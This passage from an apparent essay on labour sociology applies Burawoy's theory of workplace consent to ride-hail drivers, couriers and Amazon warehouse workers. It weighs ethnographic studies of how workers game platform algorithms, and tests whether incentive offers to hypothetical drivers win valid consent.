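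A more modest reading explains the operators' effort without assuming that they were mystified. Given the job, the pay system and an eight-hour shift, making out was sensible because it paid better, passed the time and won the respect of colleagues. Each operator acted rationally within limits that none of them had chosen, and together they produced far more than the company could have ordered them to. Burawoy's observations support this reading well, but they give much weaker support to the claim that operators would have withdrawn their effort or demanded different terms if they had understood where profit came from.

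### Despotic and hegemonic workplaces

Burawoy did not think that every workplace relies on games. In *The Politics of Production* (1985), he compared "factory regimes", the institutions that combine force and consent at work. Under a despotic regime, such as in an early nineteenth-century British mill, workers depend on the employer for their living and have little protection, so employers can get effort mainly by force.

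A hegemonic regime relies mainly on consent, though force remains in the background. The term comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for rule that the ruled largely accept. After the Second World War, unions, welfare benefits and labour law made workers in the richer countries less dependent on any single employer's goodwill. Workers could no longer lose everything by slowing down, so employers had to win effort in other ways. At Allied, these included the game and an internal labour market, through which workers could move to better jobs inside the company. Allied also had what Burawoy called an internal state, the procedures for bargaining and handling grievances, which gave workers rights and channelled their disputes.

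By the 1980s Burawoy saw a third type emerging, hegemonic despotism. Employers could now threaten to close a plant or move production elsewhere, and workers consented to concessions because they feared losing the plant and their jobs with it. For example, a union might accept a wage cut to stop a factory moving abroad.

Purcell and Brook (2022), in *At Least I'm My Own Boss!*, considerably revise this last idea and apply it to platforms. They argue that Burawoy's version relies so heavily on fear that it hardly explains consent, and that it cannot account for people who choose platform work and like it. They add governmentality, the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for governing people partly by getting them to govern themselves. Welfare offices, schools and employers teach people to treat themselves as small businesses, responsible for their own success. A ride-hail company can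 then present the absence of a human manager as freedom, and someone leaving a badly paid job with an overbearing boss may well experience it that way.

Purcell and Brook also locate the despotic part both outside the job, where benefits come with strict conditions and secure jobs are scarce, and inside it, where the company controls ratings and information and can close a driver's account. The driver therefore holds two conflicting views, which Gramsci called contradictory consciousness. She may accept the received idea that low earnings reflect her own failure to seize opportunities, while learning from experience that the app limits which opportunities she sees.

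This account fits drivers' reported mixed feelings better than Burawoy's original does. But Purcell and Brook are reinterpreting other people's studies, mostly of North American drivers, and they do not test whether ideas about enterprise cause drivers' willingness or merely help them describe it. A driver may like choosing her own hours simply because she has children to collect from school. Purcell and Brook do make one testable prediction, that shared criticism of the platform will develop mainly among drivers who have no other income, since these drivers feel the company's control most.

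Two differences between Allied and a ride-hail app make the original theory harder to apply. First, Allied guaranteed a wage, so an operator could coast at 70% and lose only the bonus. A driver paid purely by the trip earns nothing by coasting, so money alone may explain why she pushes for a few more trips. Second, operators at Allied knew the rates, while Minotakis points out that platform workers often compete to work out hidden rules that may suddenly change. He concludes that their consent is more precarious, because a worker who suspects that the rules are against her has less reason to keep playing.

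### Objections and Burawoy's own second thoughts

Critics have long argued that workers bring much of their consent with them to work. A person with a mortgage, a religious belief in hard work or a family to support may try hard before playing any game. Burawoy replied that researchers could judge the importance of the state, school or family only by starting from the labour process. Minotakis objects that Burawoy seldom went on to connect the labour process to these wider influences. For example, Burawoy never showed how any rise in individualism among workers in the 1970s related to the political turn to the right that followed. *Manufacturing the Ungendered Subject*, Salzinger's (2001) review, points to another gap, the theory's neglect of gender. Banki gives this criticism some support, because women there faced tougher rates than skilled men, which a theory built only on the rules of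 the game would not have predicted.

Burawoy's own experience is still a good answer to the stronger claim that consent comes entirely from outside the workplace. He was a very unlikely supporter of the company, yet he tried to make out anyway, so the game could evidently draw effort from someone whose beliefs opposed the company's interests. An essay in the *New Left Review* explains that Burawoy differed from the theorists he drew on by finding the sources of consent on the shop floor, whereas Gramsci had looked for them in civil society and Althusser in the ideological institutions of the state.

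Critics also object that Burawoy neglected resistance. Purcell and Brook stress that workers' games are a reaction against control as well as a way of cooperating with it. They cite research on New York taxi drivers, who repeatedly defeated the fleets' attempts to monitor their fares, including "hot seats" meant to register passengers. Workers also use the kitty to keep information from management. Burawoy could accept all of this, since he argued that such rule-bending left the company with a steady flow of engines and no serious challenge to its authority. But that argument covers only resistance within the game, and he said less about how players come to strike or organise.

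His reply also leads to the most serious logical objection, which is that the theory may be compatible with anything workers do, since it counts both an operator who meets the target and one who hides pieces from the engineers as consenting. But operators could have produced 70% every day and taken the guaranteed wage. If most had done so, or had refused to work under piece rates at all, the theory would have been wrong about Allied.

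Burawoy also thought a game would lose its hold if the result became too uncertain, because players would stop believing that their effort mattered. But Casas Gonzalez (2025), who studied a medium-sized German electronics manufacturer between 2017 and 2019, found workers trying very hard to meet unrealistic targets even though they felt the outcome was far too uncertain. They organised themselves informally, outside their managers' orders, to find creative solutions. One company does not refute the theory, but the finding suggests that something other than a winnable game can produce the same effort. It also answers the charge that no evidence could count against the theory.

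In *Manufacturing Consent revisited*, Burawoy (2012) faulted his original method for leaving out changes in markets, the role of the state and the paths that had brought people to the factory. He admitted that he had not foreseen "the political offensive against labor" under President Reagan, who dismissed striking air-traffic controllers in 1981 and whose appointees gave the federal labour board a pro-management majority. In *Ethnographic fallacies*, Burawoy (2013) blamed the mistakes in his factory studies in four countries on thinking too little about theory, and rejected the idea that he had forced theory onto the facts.

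Burawoy went further in the interview with Varela. He said his theory had been right for large companies with strong unions, but the conditions it described had more or less disappeared in the 1980s. Jobs were now so insecure, he said, that he sometimes called it a privilege to be exploited. He considered it an open question whether today's quiet workers consent or merely comply. This is a large concession, because games can explain why workers throw themselves into their work, but if workers are only not complaining, fear of losing their jobs is enough to explain it.

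### What the theory implies about legitimacy

Of the three offers to Ana, the open offer is the closest to making out, the game Burawoy described. Every driver knows the target of 50 trips and what it pays. The drivers also share an interest in keeping the target there, because the company might raise it if nearly all of them passed it easily, just as Allied's engineers might have raised a standard after seeing output of 150%.

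Under the personalised offer, Ben has in effect already had his rate cut. His target is 55 because his record shows that he can do 50. At Allied a standard applied to a job, so operators who shared the job had a reason to defend the ceiling together. Ben's target applies only to him, and other drivers don't see it or lose anything if he beats it. He can't build up a kitty either, because the app counts every trip as he completes it, so he can hide what he can do only by driving less.

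The log-off prompt gives Ana a target but no bonus for reaching it. If playing the game matters more than the money, as Burawoy believed, the prospect of reaching $90 could be enough to keep her driving. Yet Purcell and Brook regard gamification as very different from the games workers create to cope with their jobs. Ana did not choose the $90 target, and she may dismiss the message as a nuisance. The theory would apply fully only if she adopted the target as her own goal.

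If the driver keeps driving willingly in all three cases, she consents in Burawoy's sense each time, and his theory can help explain why. But it gives the company no basis for deciding which of the offers, if any, it should withdraw. Burawoy did criticize what happened at Allied on moral grounds, as exploitation, but in Marx's sense that word describes any job in which an employer profits from wage labour. If the log-off prompt is wrong for that reason, then so is the open offer, and so is an honest hourly wage under a contract that the worker has read and likes.

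## What ethnographers found among drivers, couriers and warehouse workers

Lindsey Cameron studied ride-hailing by doing the work herself, much as Burawoy had learned about making out by running a machine. Between 2016 and 2019 she drove for 160 hours, mostly in a large city on the US East Coast, and took notes on 112 rides as a passenger. In January 2018 she wrote "Fine, I'll drive" in her field notes, after noting that she really wanted to rest but the company had been sending her incentives all week.

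Cameron was studying these messages and knew what they were for, yet she went out to drive. She also had a reason to drive that other drivers lack, since every shift gave her research material. Even so, the company's records would show only that she received offers and then worked. Ethnographers can also find out that a driver had wanted to stay at home, as she had.

### Two games in one job

Cameron also interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, many of them more than once, for a total of 136 interviews. Driving was the main source of income for 50 of the drivers. Cameron (2022), in *"Making Out" While Driving*, reports that the 63 drivers were playing two quite different games.

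In the relational game, drivers try to give passengers a good ride and keep score by ratings and compliments. One driver carried three phone chargers, an umbrella and two blankets for passengers. When two hungry football fans got stuck in traffic in his car, he gave them water and summer sausage and joked that they would talk about him for the rest of their lives. Another driver spent two months trying to raise his rating from 4.8 to 4.9, just for fun.

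The company required only a rating in the mid-fours, so Cameron argues that the extra tenth of a point brought him no concrete benefit. Relational players did not report earning more in tips either. The ratings chase is therefore better evidence for Burawoy's theory than making out was, because at Allied nobody could tell whether the game or the extra pay motivated workers. The evidence would be weaker under Uber Pro, where the same improvement could bring a driver up to the rating required for a higher tier.

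In the efficiency game, drivers try to earn as much as possible per minute. They keep conversation short, and some put a bag on the front seat so nobody sits there. One driver refused to take passengers through a McDonald's drive-through because he would earn 17 cents a minute while waiting and his car would smell of fries. Many kept their own spreadsheets or ledgers because the app's earnings figures left out fuel, waiting time and wear on the car.

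Relational players tended to describe the company as a partner. They usually followed the app's suggestions about where and when to drive, and one said he accepted 98% or 99% of rides. Efficiency players thought of the company as an opponent, and some drove away from surge areas on principle. One of them believed that the software gave him long trips whenever he was close to a bonus, to make him run out of time. He may have been right, but a few long trips in a row can also happen by chance, and neither he nor Cameron could see how the software assigned them.

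The company got hard work both from drivers who distrusted it and from drivers who admired it. But Cameron does not claim that games alone produce consent or long-term commitment. She notes that drivers may also stay because they need the money, have no better job to go to or enjoy the work.

She found no relationship between drivers' economic dependence and the game they played. This is weak evidence against Purcell and Brook's prediction that criticism would come mainly from drivers with no other income. It is weak because all but one of her drivers used the money for household essentials, so she could observe few who could easily do without it.

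Drivers could also stop playing. The company temporarily banned one man, who had called himself its partner, after a customer made a dubious complaint. It reinstated him, but he told Cameron he had finally realised "what type of situation he was in". He no longer mentioned either game and soon left. His earlier enthusiasm had been real, but it depended on a belief about the company that one bad experience overturned.

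### Many small choices

Cameron spent seven years in total on the research and published a second account in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. Cameron (2024) argues that the software splits the job into many separate moments, each leaving the driver a narrow choice. Drivers can accept or decline a ride, follow the suggested route or take another, and talk to the passenger or stay quiet. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine, Cameron called this choice "small but real" and suggested it is one reason people like the work so much.

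Cameron identifies two sets of tactics that drivers use when making these choices. Drivers using engagement tactics generally follow the app's nudges, while those using deviance tactics manipulate what they feed into the system, for example by switching the app on and off or by declining several rides in a row to push up the surge price.

She argues that both sets of tactics produce consent, much as Burawoy used the term, and align workers' efforts with managers' interests. Drivers feel skilful whether they follow the app well or game it. In an interview republished by Knowledge at Wharton, she explains that these choices ultimately help the company because they keep drivers online.

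Suppose Ana is driving at six on a Friday and declines three requests, hoping that prices will rise. Twenty minutes later she accepts a trip that pays $4 more than usual. Three passengers have had to wait and the company has paid an extra $4, but Ana is still on the road at the busiest time of the week and feels she has beaten the system. If she had been unable to decline requests, she might have gone home at six. Cameron's argument depends on drivers staying longer because they can use such tactics. She can learn from interviews why drivers think they stay, but not how long the same drivers would have worked without the tactics.

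Her two accounts are also hard to reconcile. In 2022 she described efficiency players, some of whom manipulated the algorithm, as people who felt they were losing and doubted their own competence. In 2024 she wrote that manipulating it helps drivers see themselves as skilful. Both can be true if a driver enjoys winning single moves but thinks she is losing overall. But then she is enthusiastic about the moves, and it is less clear that she participates enthusiastically in the job.

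Another objection in *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* is that Cameron implicitly assumes all drivers can use deviance tactics equally. Vasudevan and Chan's research partly supports this objection. They found that drivers in small cities and rural areas tended to be less selective about requests because they received fewer of them. A driver who gets one request an hour can decline it in the same way as a driver in Manhattan, but she loses far more by doing so.

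*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) reviews research on platform work and looks beyond the single shift for the causes of workers' willingness. The three researchers argue that platforms direct workers partly by appealing to independence and self-expression, as in Lyft's slogan "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you." They add that workers may feel they are developing skills when they are learning things that are no use on another platform, such as how to game Uber's surge prices. This argument brings Cameron closer to Purcell and Brook. Like them, the three reinterpret other people's findings, and they don't establish how many drivers took the slogans seriously.

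### Grinding and playing against the app

Vasudevan and Chan studied how drivers responded to Uber's April 2018 redesign of its driver app. They analysed the app and 157 discussions from 2018 to 2020 on UberPeople.net, a large online forum run by drivers. Neither of them drove for Uber. They reworded the posts they quoted to prevent anyone from tracing the drivers, so the exact phrases in their article are not evidence of how drivers talk.

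Vasudevan and Chan call one way of working "grinding", a term from video games for repeating a dull task for an eventual reward. One driver had spent nearly a whole week on a Quest and could do little else. Others described losing track of time, which Vasudevan and Chan compare to the trance that gambling machines can produce. Some grinders were uneasy about this. One wrote that the job felt like an addiction and that he was accepting Quests that weren't worth the work.

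Sarah Mason drew a similar comparison from her own experience. Bachmann says she was driving for Lyft and DoorDash at the time of her 2018 article. According to Vasudevan and Chan, she argued that Lyft's challenges resembled gambling because they were unpredictable. Like Mason, drivers on the forum found that after they completed one challenge, the next required more effort and paid less.

Ben would notice this if the company kept raising his target in response to his record, but also if it were cutting bonuses for everyone. Mason's account and the forum posts therefore fit personalised targeting but don't show that it took place.

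Other drivers used the app in ways Uber had not intended, which Vasudevan and Chan call "oppositional play". These games had their own names and rules, and drivers learned them from each other.

| Game | What the driver does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mario Karting | Collects a fixed surge bonus in a busy area, then leaves and uses it on an ordinary trip in a neighbouring town | Uber, which pays the bonus without getting a driver where it needs one |
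| Longhauling | Takes a route with more miles after the passenger has accepted a fixed price | Uber, whose share of the fare shrinks |
| Shuffling | Avoids the passenger for five minutes and collects a $5 no-show fee | The passenger |
| Cherry-picking | Declines trips that look badly paid | Passengers who wait longer, and the drivers who get those trips instead |

Longhauling worked because Uber charged the passenger a fixed price but paid the driver partly by distance. Suppose a passenger pays $30 and the driver would get $20 for the suggested 16-mile route, leaving Uber $10. The driver instead takes a 22-mile motorway route that is just as fast. At $1 for each extra mile, he gets $26 and Uber keeps $4. After $1.80 in running costs for the extra miles, he is $4.20 better off. Some drivers posted screenshots of trips on which Uber had lost money, with the negative amount circled.

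App updates can end a game like this. Where Upfront Fares now set the driver's pay before the trip, drivers generally have little reason to drive extra miles. The list describes what drivers did between 2018 and 2020, so some of the games may no longer work.

Drivers elsewhere have invented games too. Vasudevan and Chan cite Manriquez's ethnography of Uber drivers in Monterrey, Mexico, who planned their movements and managed their customers in a game of "earning coins". They also cite Chen's research on Chinese taxi drivers, who used bots and worked on several platforms at once to game DiDi's algorithms.

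### Consent or resistance

Vasudevan and Chan classify oppositional play as resistance, while Cameron argues that very similar behaviour produces consent. A driver who declines trips until a better one arrives could count as resisting in the first study and consenting in the second.

Vasudevan and Chan base their view on what drivers intend and how they use the app. Uber designed the surge bonus to bring drivers into a busy area, but in Mario Karting drivers use it to pay for a trip somewhere else. These drivers also say that they distrust Uber and want to take back some of its share. Cameron looks instead at the effect on the working day. The driver stays on the road, works energetically and feels in charge, so the company gets most of what it wants from her even if she sees it as an enemy.

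Consent and resistance are closer than they sound. Vasudevan and Chan conclude that drivers who resist Uber's regime also "ultimately consent" to it, because Uber sets the conditions of the work and can close their accounts. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) describes some of what gig workers do as covert resistance, meaning hidden actions that undermine a company's control. In older service jobs, call centre staff resisted covertly by hanging up on rude callers in ways that managers could not trace. A driver who shuffles a passenger for wasting his time is doing something similar.

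Part of the dispute disappears once we specify what a driver consents to or resists. She can resist the rule that ties the bonus to trips in the busy area and still willingly take part in ride-hailing on the company's terms. No observation could show that only one of these descriptions is right.

But there is also a factual disagreement about whether gaming the app strengthens or weakens drivers' attachment to the company. If Cameron is right, the games give drivers small victories that keep them working. Vasudevan and Chan suggest that Uber's constant redesigns also escalate drivers' collective grievances, in which case the same games could be a step towards leaving or organising. Mason's discussion of mass log-offs shows how hard it is to tell. Drivers go offline together in what looks like a small strike, but return when the surge price has risen. Mason thought this might give them a sense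 of autonomy while reinforcing their consent to the rules.

An app update that ends a game would help test whether the game itself keeps drivers on the road, as Cameron's argument implies. Suppose longhauling earns some drivers $30 a week and Uber stops it in one city. In a similar city, Uber leaves longhauling alone but lowers pay rates so that comparable drivers also lose $30. If drivers who lost longhauling cut their hours more than those who lost only the money, the game itself was keeping them on the road. If both groups cut their hours equally, longhauling was mainly a source of income. The test needs the second city because people may well drive less simply because they earn less.

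Researchers could also track whether drivers who game the app are more likely than similar drivers to quit, strike or join an association, which would favour the resistance reading. Sherman, whose study of luxury hotels both sides cite, observed that workers who thought managers had gone too far withdrew their consent by holding back work or leaving. Vasudevan and Chan mention Maffie's finding that drivers who took part in online communities were more interested in joining a labour association. This fits the resistance reading, but angry drivers may seek out both forums and associations, so it does not show that sharing tricks made them want to organise.

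Neither result would settle whether drivers' consent is valid, because a driver who games the surge map may understand the job better than one who trusts every suggestion.

### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse workers face tighter control than drivers, because they can lose their jobs for falling behind. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how workers at Amazon's US warehouses responded to this control. Between 2020 and 2022 Cheon observed three of their online communities and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. She had no direct access to the warehouses, so the study relies on what workers told her and each other.

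Scanners record how many items each person handles per hour and how long they take between scans. Workers in the online communities wrote that Amazon expected new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, to handle over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 at peak times. After a few minutes without a scan, the system may log "time off task", and the worker may have to explain the gap to a manager. One interviewee said that two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

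Workers had many tricks for dealing with these numbers. Someone with ten identical books to shelve would scan one book and the shelf ten times in quick succession, then put all ten away together, which made their average time look shorter. Two neighbours covered each other's bathroom breaks by scanning an item at the absent person's station. A picker who got a badly spread-out route could log out for five minutes while the system reassigned it, then log back in to get a better one.

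The last trick passes the bad route on to a colleague, who never learns where it came from. Allied's operators also made trouble for one another, but they at least knew who had held them up. The bathroom trick, by contrast, depends on neighbours helping each other.

Cheon and Erickson argue that workers can consent and resist at the same time. Workers who exploit the tracking system while accepting its goals, as with the books, engage in "active consenting-resistance." The "passive" form is breaking a rule unnoticed, for instance by resting on cases of water because there are no chairs. They reserve "non-consenting resistance" for avoiding the work altogether, such as by faking a location to clock in from elsewhere.

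They speak of consent because workers can choose whether to use a trick. This shows that the tricks are voluntary, but not that the pace is. A picker who would lose her job for picking only 180 items an hour has good reason to fake a higher number even if she thinks the system is unjust. Her position is more like that of Burawoy's colleagues at Banki, who had no guaranteed wage, than that of the operators at Allied.

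Some tricks also serve management less well than the theory suggests. Cheon and Erickson argue that the tricks largely serve management's interests because they keep productivity rates high. But a trick that changes only the order of the scans may raise the measured rate without moving any more goods. The company gains only if the worker does more work, or at least stays in a job she would otherwise leave. Cheon and Erickson's interviews provide little evidence of either, though one man explained the book trick with obvious pride.

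Warehouse managers can correct a worker's record if the system has logged a break by mistake, so it helps to be on good terms with them. Operators at Allied, the factory Burawoy studied, likewise benefited from being friendly with the people who handed out tools. Some warehouse workers complained that managers used this power unfairly. A ride-hail driver who distrusts her figures usually has to contact a support line instead, and Cameron found that line hard to reach and often no help.

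### Hidden rules and solitary play

Cameron's interviews can be used to check Minotakis's argument that hidden, changing rules make consent more precarious. The drivers she interviewed often did not know what the next trip would pay or why they were given that trip.

But what they told her only partly supports Minotakis. Efficiency players mistrusted the app because they could not check whether it gave them good trips. The rules were just as hidden from relational players, yet most of them seemed content. One attributed his earnings to God and the algorithm, and another had learned that he was in the top ten per cent of drivers but had no idea what the ranking measured.

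Cameron attributes the difference to whether drivers could tell that they had won. A five-star rating appears on the screen, so a relational player knows how she is doing even if she does not know how the company uses the number. An efficiency player wants to know whether she could have earned more, and the app does not show this. Cameron cites a study of seamstresses by Ranganathan and Benson that fits this explanation. The seamstresses were more willing to embrace electronic counters that measured their output accurately, and such counts could turn the work into a game and raise productivity.

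Minotakis's argument therefore applies best to workers who measure their success by what they earn. Those who measure it by ratings, as the driver who left after his ban had done, may cooperate more steadily from day to day, but their cooperation depends on trust in rules they have not seen.

Changes to the app have made some rules clearer and others less clear. Cameron's efficiency players would have welcomed Upfront Fares. But the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, reports that after Uber introduced dynamic pay, researchers could no longer predict a trip's pay from past earnings on similar trips. A driver may now know exactly what a request will pay but find it harder to judge whether to wait for a better one.

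Drivers may also keep playing after the rules change. When Uber replaced its surge multipliers with fixed bonuses, forum users complained that they would earn less, then began learning how the new system worked, which led to tactics such as Mario Karting. This is evidence against the idea that unpredictable rules simply wear down drivers' commitment, although the forum posts would leave out drivers who gave up at that point.

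The other difference from the factory is that drivers mostly play alone. At Allied, operators asked each other about their rates and admired good players. When Cameron asked one driver whether he ever saw other drivers, he said he saw their car icons when he opened the passenger app. Most of her interviewees did not know any other drivers.

Online forums give drivers some of the contact with coworkers that they otherwise lack. Users of UberPeople.net explained their games to newcomers, argued about whether shuffling was fair, and called drivers who did whatever Uber suggested "ants". They could also compare screenshots of their ratings and pay. But forum users can do little to enforce a limit on output, because a driver who takes every badly paid trip doesn't have to read their criticism, whereas Allied's operators could shun a colleague who handed in too many pieces.

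Couriers appear less isolated. Cheon and Erickson describe Kusk and Bossen's ethnography of food couriers at Wolt, who adjusted their hours, vehicles and choice of tasks with help from networks of fellow workers. Vasudevan and Chan cite research on couriers in Europe who used WhatsApp groups to share concerns and arrange meetings.

Working in the same building doesn't guarantee that workers share a game either. The warehouse workers Cheon and Erickson studied rarely exchanged tips in person, because the pace was high and their stations kept them apart, so they learned about the system online. But in a study of food distribution work that Cheon and Erickson discuss, Gent found a small group of workers who understood their situation well enough to coordinate slowdowns. Workers' isolation seems to depend at least as much on how a company organises the work as on whether software manages it.

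### People the studies miss

Most ride-hail drivers leave within six months, according to estimates Cameron cites, but the drivers she interviewed had been driving for 14 months on average. People who dislike a job tend to leave it sooner, so a researcher who hails cars will seldom meet them.

Suppose 100 people start driving every month. Half of them dislike the work and quit after two months, and the other half like it and stay for 20. Once the numbers settle, there will be 100 drivers who dislike the job and 1,000 who like it. A researcher who picks drivers at random will find that about 91% like their work, even though half of the people who tried it disliked it.

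Cameron reduced this problem by going back to many of her drivers after 18 to 24 months, which is how she learned about the man who left after his ban. She could not eliminate it, because she had to find people while they were driving and some did not take part again. Her finding that most drivers like the work is therefore good evidence about people who stay, but much weaker evidence about whether an average newcomer is glad to have accepted the job.

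Forum evidence is biased in a different way. Most of Cameron's drivers did not use forums, and people who spend their free time discussing Uber's bonus rules probably care about those rules more than most. Vasudevan and Chan also chose discussions with at least 50 comments, which favours subjects that drivers argue about. In one poll on the forum, over 75% of participants considered Uber Pro worthless, but Vasudevan and Chan warn that the poll is not statistically representative. One advantage of the forum over interviews is that drivers were talking to each other and not trying to impress a researcher.

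Cheon also recruited warehouse workers from online communities, and most were in their twenties. Many people she contacted refused to talk, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or were too tired. Those who were too tired might well have given a different answer about whether the work felt like a game.

More basically, the research doesn't establish what drivers would accept if they knew how the company set their incentives. Some of Cameron's relational players learned that the app made different offers to different drivers, and they did not seem to mind. One said he usually completed his incentive and the company then paid him what it had promised. Other platform workers have reacted angrily. Cameron and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and others in which workers who noticed a platform experimenting with their ratings and pay complained that it treated them like "lab-rat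 freelancers".

These reactions are relevant to the personalised offer, but both groups had learned only that offers differ. Ben would need to know that his own target is higher because he works hard. The driver who did not mind might have put the differences down to luck, and might have minded if he had found out that taking a few weeks off would get him an easier target.

A company or an independent researcher could test this by explaining to a random half of drivers how the software set their targets. If the informed drivers took up the bonus as often as the others, their earlier acceptance probably did not depend on ignorance. They might still resent the offer and accept it because they needed the $60, so the researcher should also ask whether they would prefer one published target for everyone. Ana might not care, since her target would be 50 either way, but Ben would have a good reason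 to say yes.

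## The case for respecting workers' own choices

Ben might prefer one published target for everyone, but he is still free to ignore the $60 bonus. People who defend such incentives put most weight on that freedom. They think a bonus is legitimate, however effective it is, if the worker understands it and is free to refuse it.

After Uber and Lyft settled a lawsuit in 2024 over whether their Massachusetts drivers were employees, Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, called for a framework in which people can "choose work that fits the rhythms of their lives". Weil (2026) quotes him in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* in order to disagree. Economists tend to reason from behaviour and presume that someone who takes an offer she could have refused expects to be better off. Management researchers make narrower claims. *Algorithmic Management* cites Möhlmann, who concluded that algorithmic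 nudges need not be unethical, and Wiener and colleagues, who concluded that workers do not necessarily see control by software as bad.

At a conference covered in Knowledge at Wharton's *People Love Games but Does Gamification Work*, Sebastian Deterding, a game designer and academic, said that people choose a leisure game to suit their mood and switch it off when they stop liking it. He doubted that a game an employer forces on people could compare. Defenders of Uber's Quests can use this standard to reply that drivers are free to ignore the Quests.

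An incentive can be effective without being objectionable. Almost every driver in Ana's position would accept a company offer of $600 for five extra trips, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation, because the offer works by being good for the driver. Critics therefore have to object to what Ana knows, how free she is to refuse, or how an incentive influences her.

### Testing the three offers for valid consent

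Valid consent has to be informed, but Ana doesn't need to know everything about an offer. Most people who buy a train ticket validly consent without knowing how the railway set the fare. A workable standard is that she must know whatever would matter to a reasonable person making the decision, above all what she has to do, what she gets and what she risks. Her consent must also be voluntary, and most accounts hold that manipulation, like coercion, makes it involuntary. Finally, she must be competent to decide, as adults normally are unless something like exhaustion or drink impairs their judgment.

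The open offer meets these conditions about as well as any offer at work does. Ana knows the target, the sum and the deadline, loses nothing by ignoring them, and has all week to think. She cannot know how many requests she will get or whether her car will break down, but people can validly accept a risk they know about.

Under the personalised offer, Ana knows just as much about what she must do and what she will earn, but the app does not tell her that her target comes from her own record. A defender can answer that people accept individual terms all the time, such as when colleagues negotiate different salaries or a supermarket sends its customers different coupons. If Ana would still take $60 for 50 trips knowing how her target was set, the omission makes no difference to her decision.

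How the company sets targets could matter to Ben's consent because of the ratchet effect. If he completes 55 trips this week, his target may rise to 60 next week. If he then misses 60 but could have reached 55 again, he gains $60 this week only to miss out on it the next. He can't weigh this possible loss if he doesn't know about it, so his consent to the five extra trips is not fully informed. The company could largely fix this by adding a sentence to the screen explaining how it sets targets.

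The log-off prompt informs Ana better, since its message is true and the tenth trip pays the $9 she expects. She can also go offline with one tap. If her nine trips took half an hour each, she has driven for only four and a half hours and is presumably fit to decide. Her agreement to a tenth trip is therefore valid unless the message manipulated her. The conditions of consent cannot settle whether it did, because calling her choice "voluntary" already assumes that she was not manipulated.

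Some drivers might welcome the message. *Why Flexibility Matters* (Reyes-Pinilla and Freedman, 2026), a report that Uber commissioned, studied 24 rideshare drivers and couriers. One driver, who also cared for family, said, "If I make $90 a day, that's good." Somebody with that goal might like to know at $81 that one more trip would reach it. But most of these workers had chosen their own targets, such as the rent or a utility bill, and used them to decide when to stop. Ana did not choose the $90, so the prompt may conflict with a limit she set for herself. A company that wanted to respect her choice could let her enter the number and turn the message off.

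### What drivers gain from choosing their hours

In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) give the best-known estimate of what this freedom is worth. They used Uber's hourly records of UberX drivers in the United States from September 2015 to April 2016, and fitted their model to 197,517 regular drivers in 20 large cities. The drivers' hours varied so much that someone who worked in a three-hour block one week had only a 47% chance of working in the same block the next.

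Chen and colleagues estimated each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay for which she would work in a given hour. If a driver works when the expected pay is $15 an hour but stays at home when it is $25, her time is evidently worth more to her when she stays at home. From many such decisions, they estimated how each driver's reservation wage usually varied over the week and how much it shifted unexpectedly. They then calculated her surplus, the amount by which her pay exceeded her reservation wage.

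Suppose Ana nets $18 an hour. On Thursday evening she would drive for anything above $12, so an hour's work gives her a surplus of $6. On Friday her son is ill, and she would not leave him for less than $30. If she can decide hour by hour, she drives on Thursday, stays at home on Friday and keeps the $6. If she had to commit to both hours in advance, she would gain $6 on Thursday and lose $12 on Friday, so she might well turn the job down.

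The researchers calculated how much drivers would work, and how much surplus they would get, under less flexible arrangements at the same pay.

| What drivers can decide | Median hours per week | Median surplus per week |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour, as on Uber | 15.3 | $154 |
| Their hours each day, but not in response to surprises during the day | 7.1 | $49 |
| Each day, whether to work a full eight-hour shift, as in a taxi | 3.1 | $19 |
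| Their hours each week, but not in response to surprises during the week | 2.5 | $12 |
| One weekly schedule, fixed for a month | 0 | $0 |

The median driver earned about $330 a week, so $154 is a large gain. Most of that gain comes from being able to react to unexpected events. The median driver would need 54% more pay to give up only the freedom to react within the day.

These figures describe people who had already chosen Uber and probably care more about flexible hours than most workers do. The researchers also assumed that drivers knew what they could expect to earn in each hour of each week. If drivers overestimate their earnings, they work some hours they would otherwise have refused, and the model counts those hours as gains. The researchers did not try to predict how pay would change if everyone had to work shifts. One of the four researchers worked for Uber and another held Uber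 stock options, though the company had no right to influence the findings.

Another limit, more important for judging incentives, is that the model infers what drivers want from when they drive. If an on-screen message kept a driver working for an hour she later regretted, the data would look the same as if she had wanted to work that hour. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers value being able to stop, but it cannot show whether a company's influence on drivers who kept working was acceptable.

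In *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) used an experiment at Uber that changed drivers' expected earnings. They compared a fixed five-hour shift on Friday evenings with a job in which drivers pick their own five hours and can change them once a week. The average driver would need 43% more pay to accept the fixed shift. About half of that extra pay was for losing the ability to change plans, which women valued at 38% of pay and men at 19%.

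The same experiment is relevant to the log-off prompt. Starting a shift takes some trouble, so it takes much less to persuade drivers to keep driving than to bring them out from home. A company therefore has a reason to approach Ana just as she is about to stop, and Ana has a reason to agree because she has already gone to the trouble of coming out.

It is less clear that a target like $90 would sway her. In 1997 Camerer and colleagues found that New York taxi drivers worked less when they were earning more per hour, as they would if they stopped on reaching a daily income target. Farber later re-examined taxi drivers' behavior and found this pattern in only a small fraction of them. If most drivers do not work to a daily target, many will probably dismiss the prompt, and defenders can fairly say that critics exaggerate its effect.

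Food couriers seem to value flexibility too. Oberholzer-Gee (2021) found that the vast majority of a large sample placed significant value on it. Reyes-Pinilla and Freedman cite a figure from this research that equates forcing couriers into their least-preferred hours with a 57.4% pay cut. But that figure describes the worst possible schedule for each person, which few employers would set out to impose.

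They also cite an experiment by Mas and Pallais as evidence that workers across the labour market value flexibility highly. The average participant wanted 20% more pay to accept a schedule that a manager could change unpredictably. Yet Chen, Chevalier and colleagues note that the participants, who were applicants to a call centre, would on average give up little pay for flexibility. Most were apparently content with regular hours and mainly disliked having a manager change their schedules unpredictably. Uber drivers' strong preference for choosing every hour may therefore be unusual.

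### What workers say in surveys

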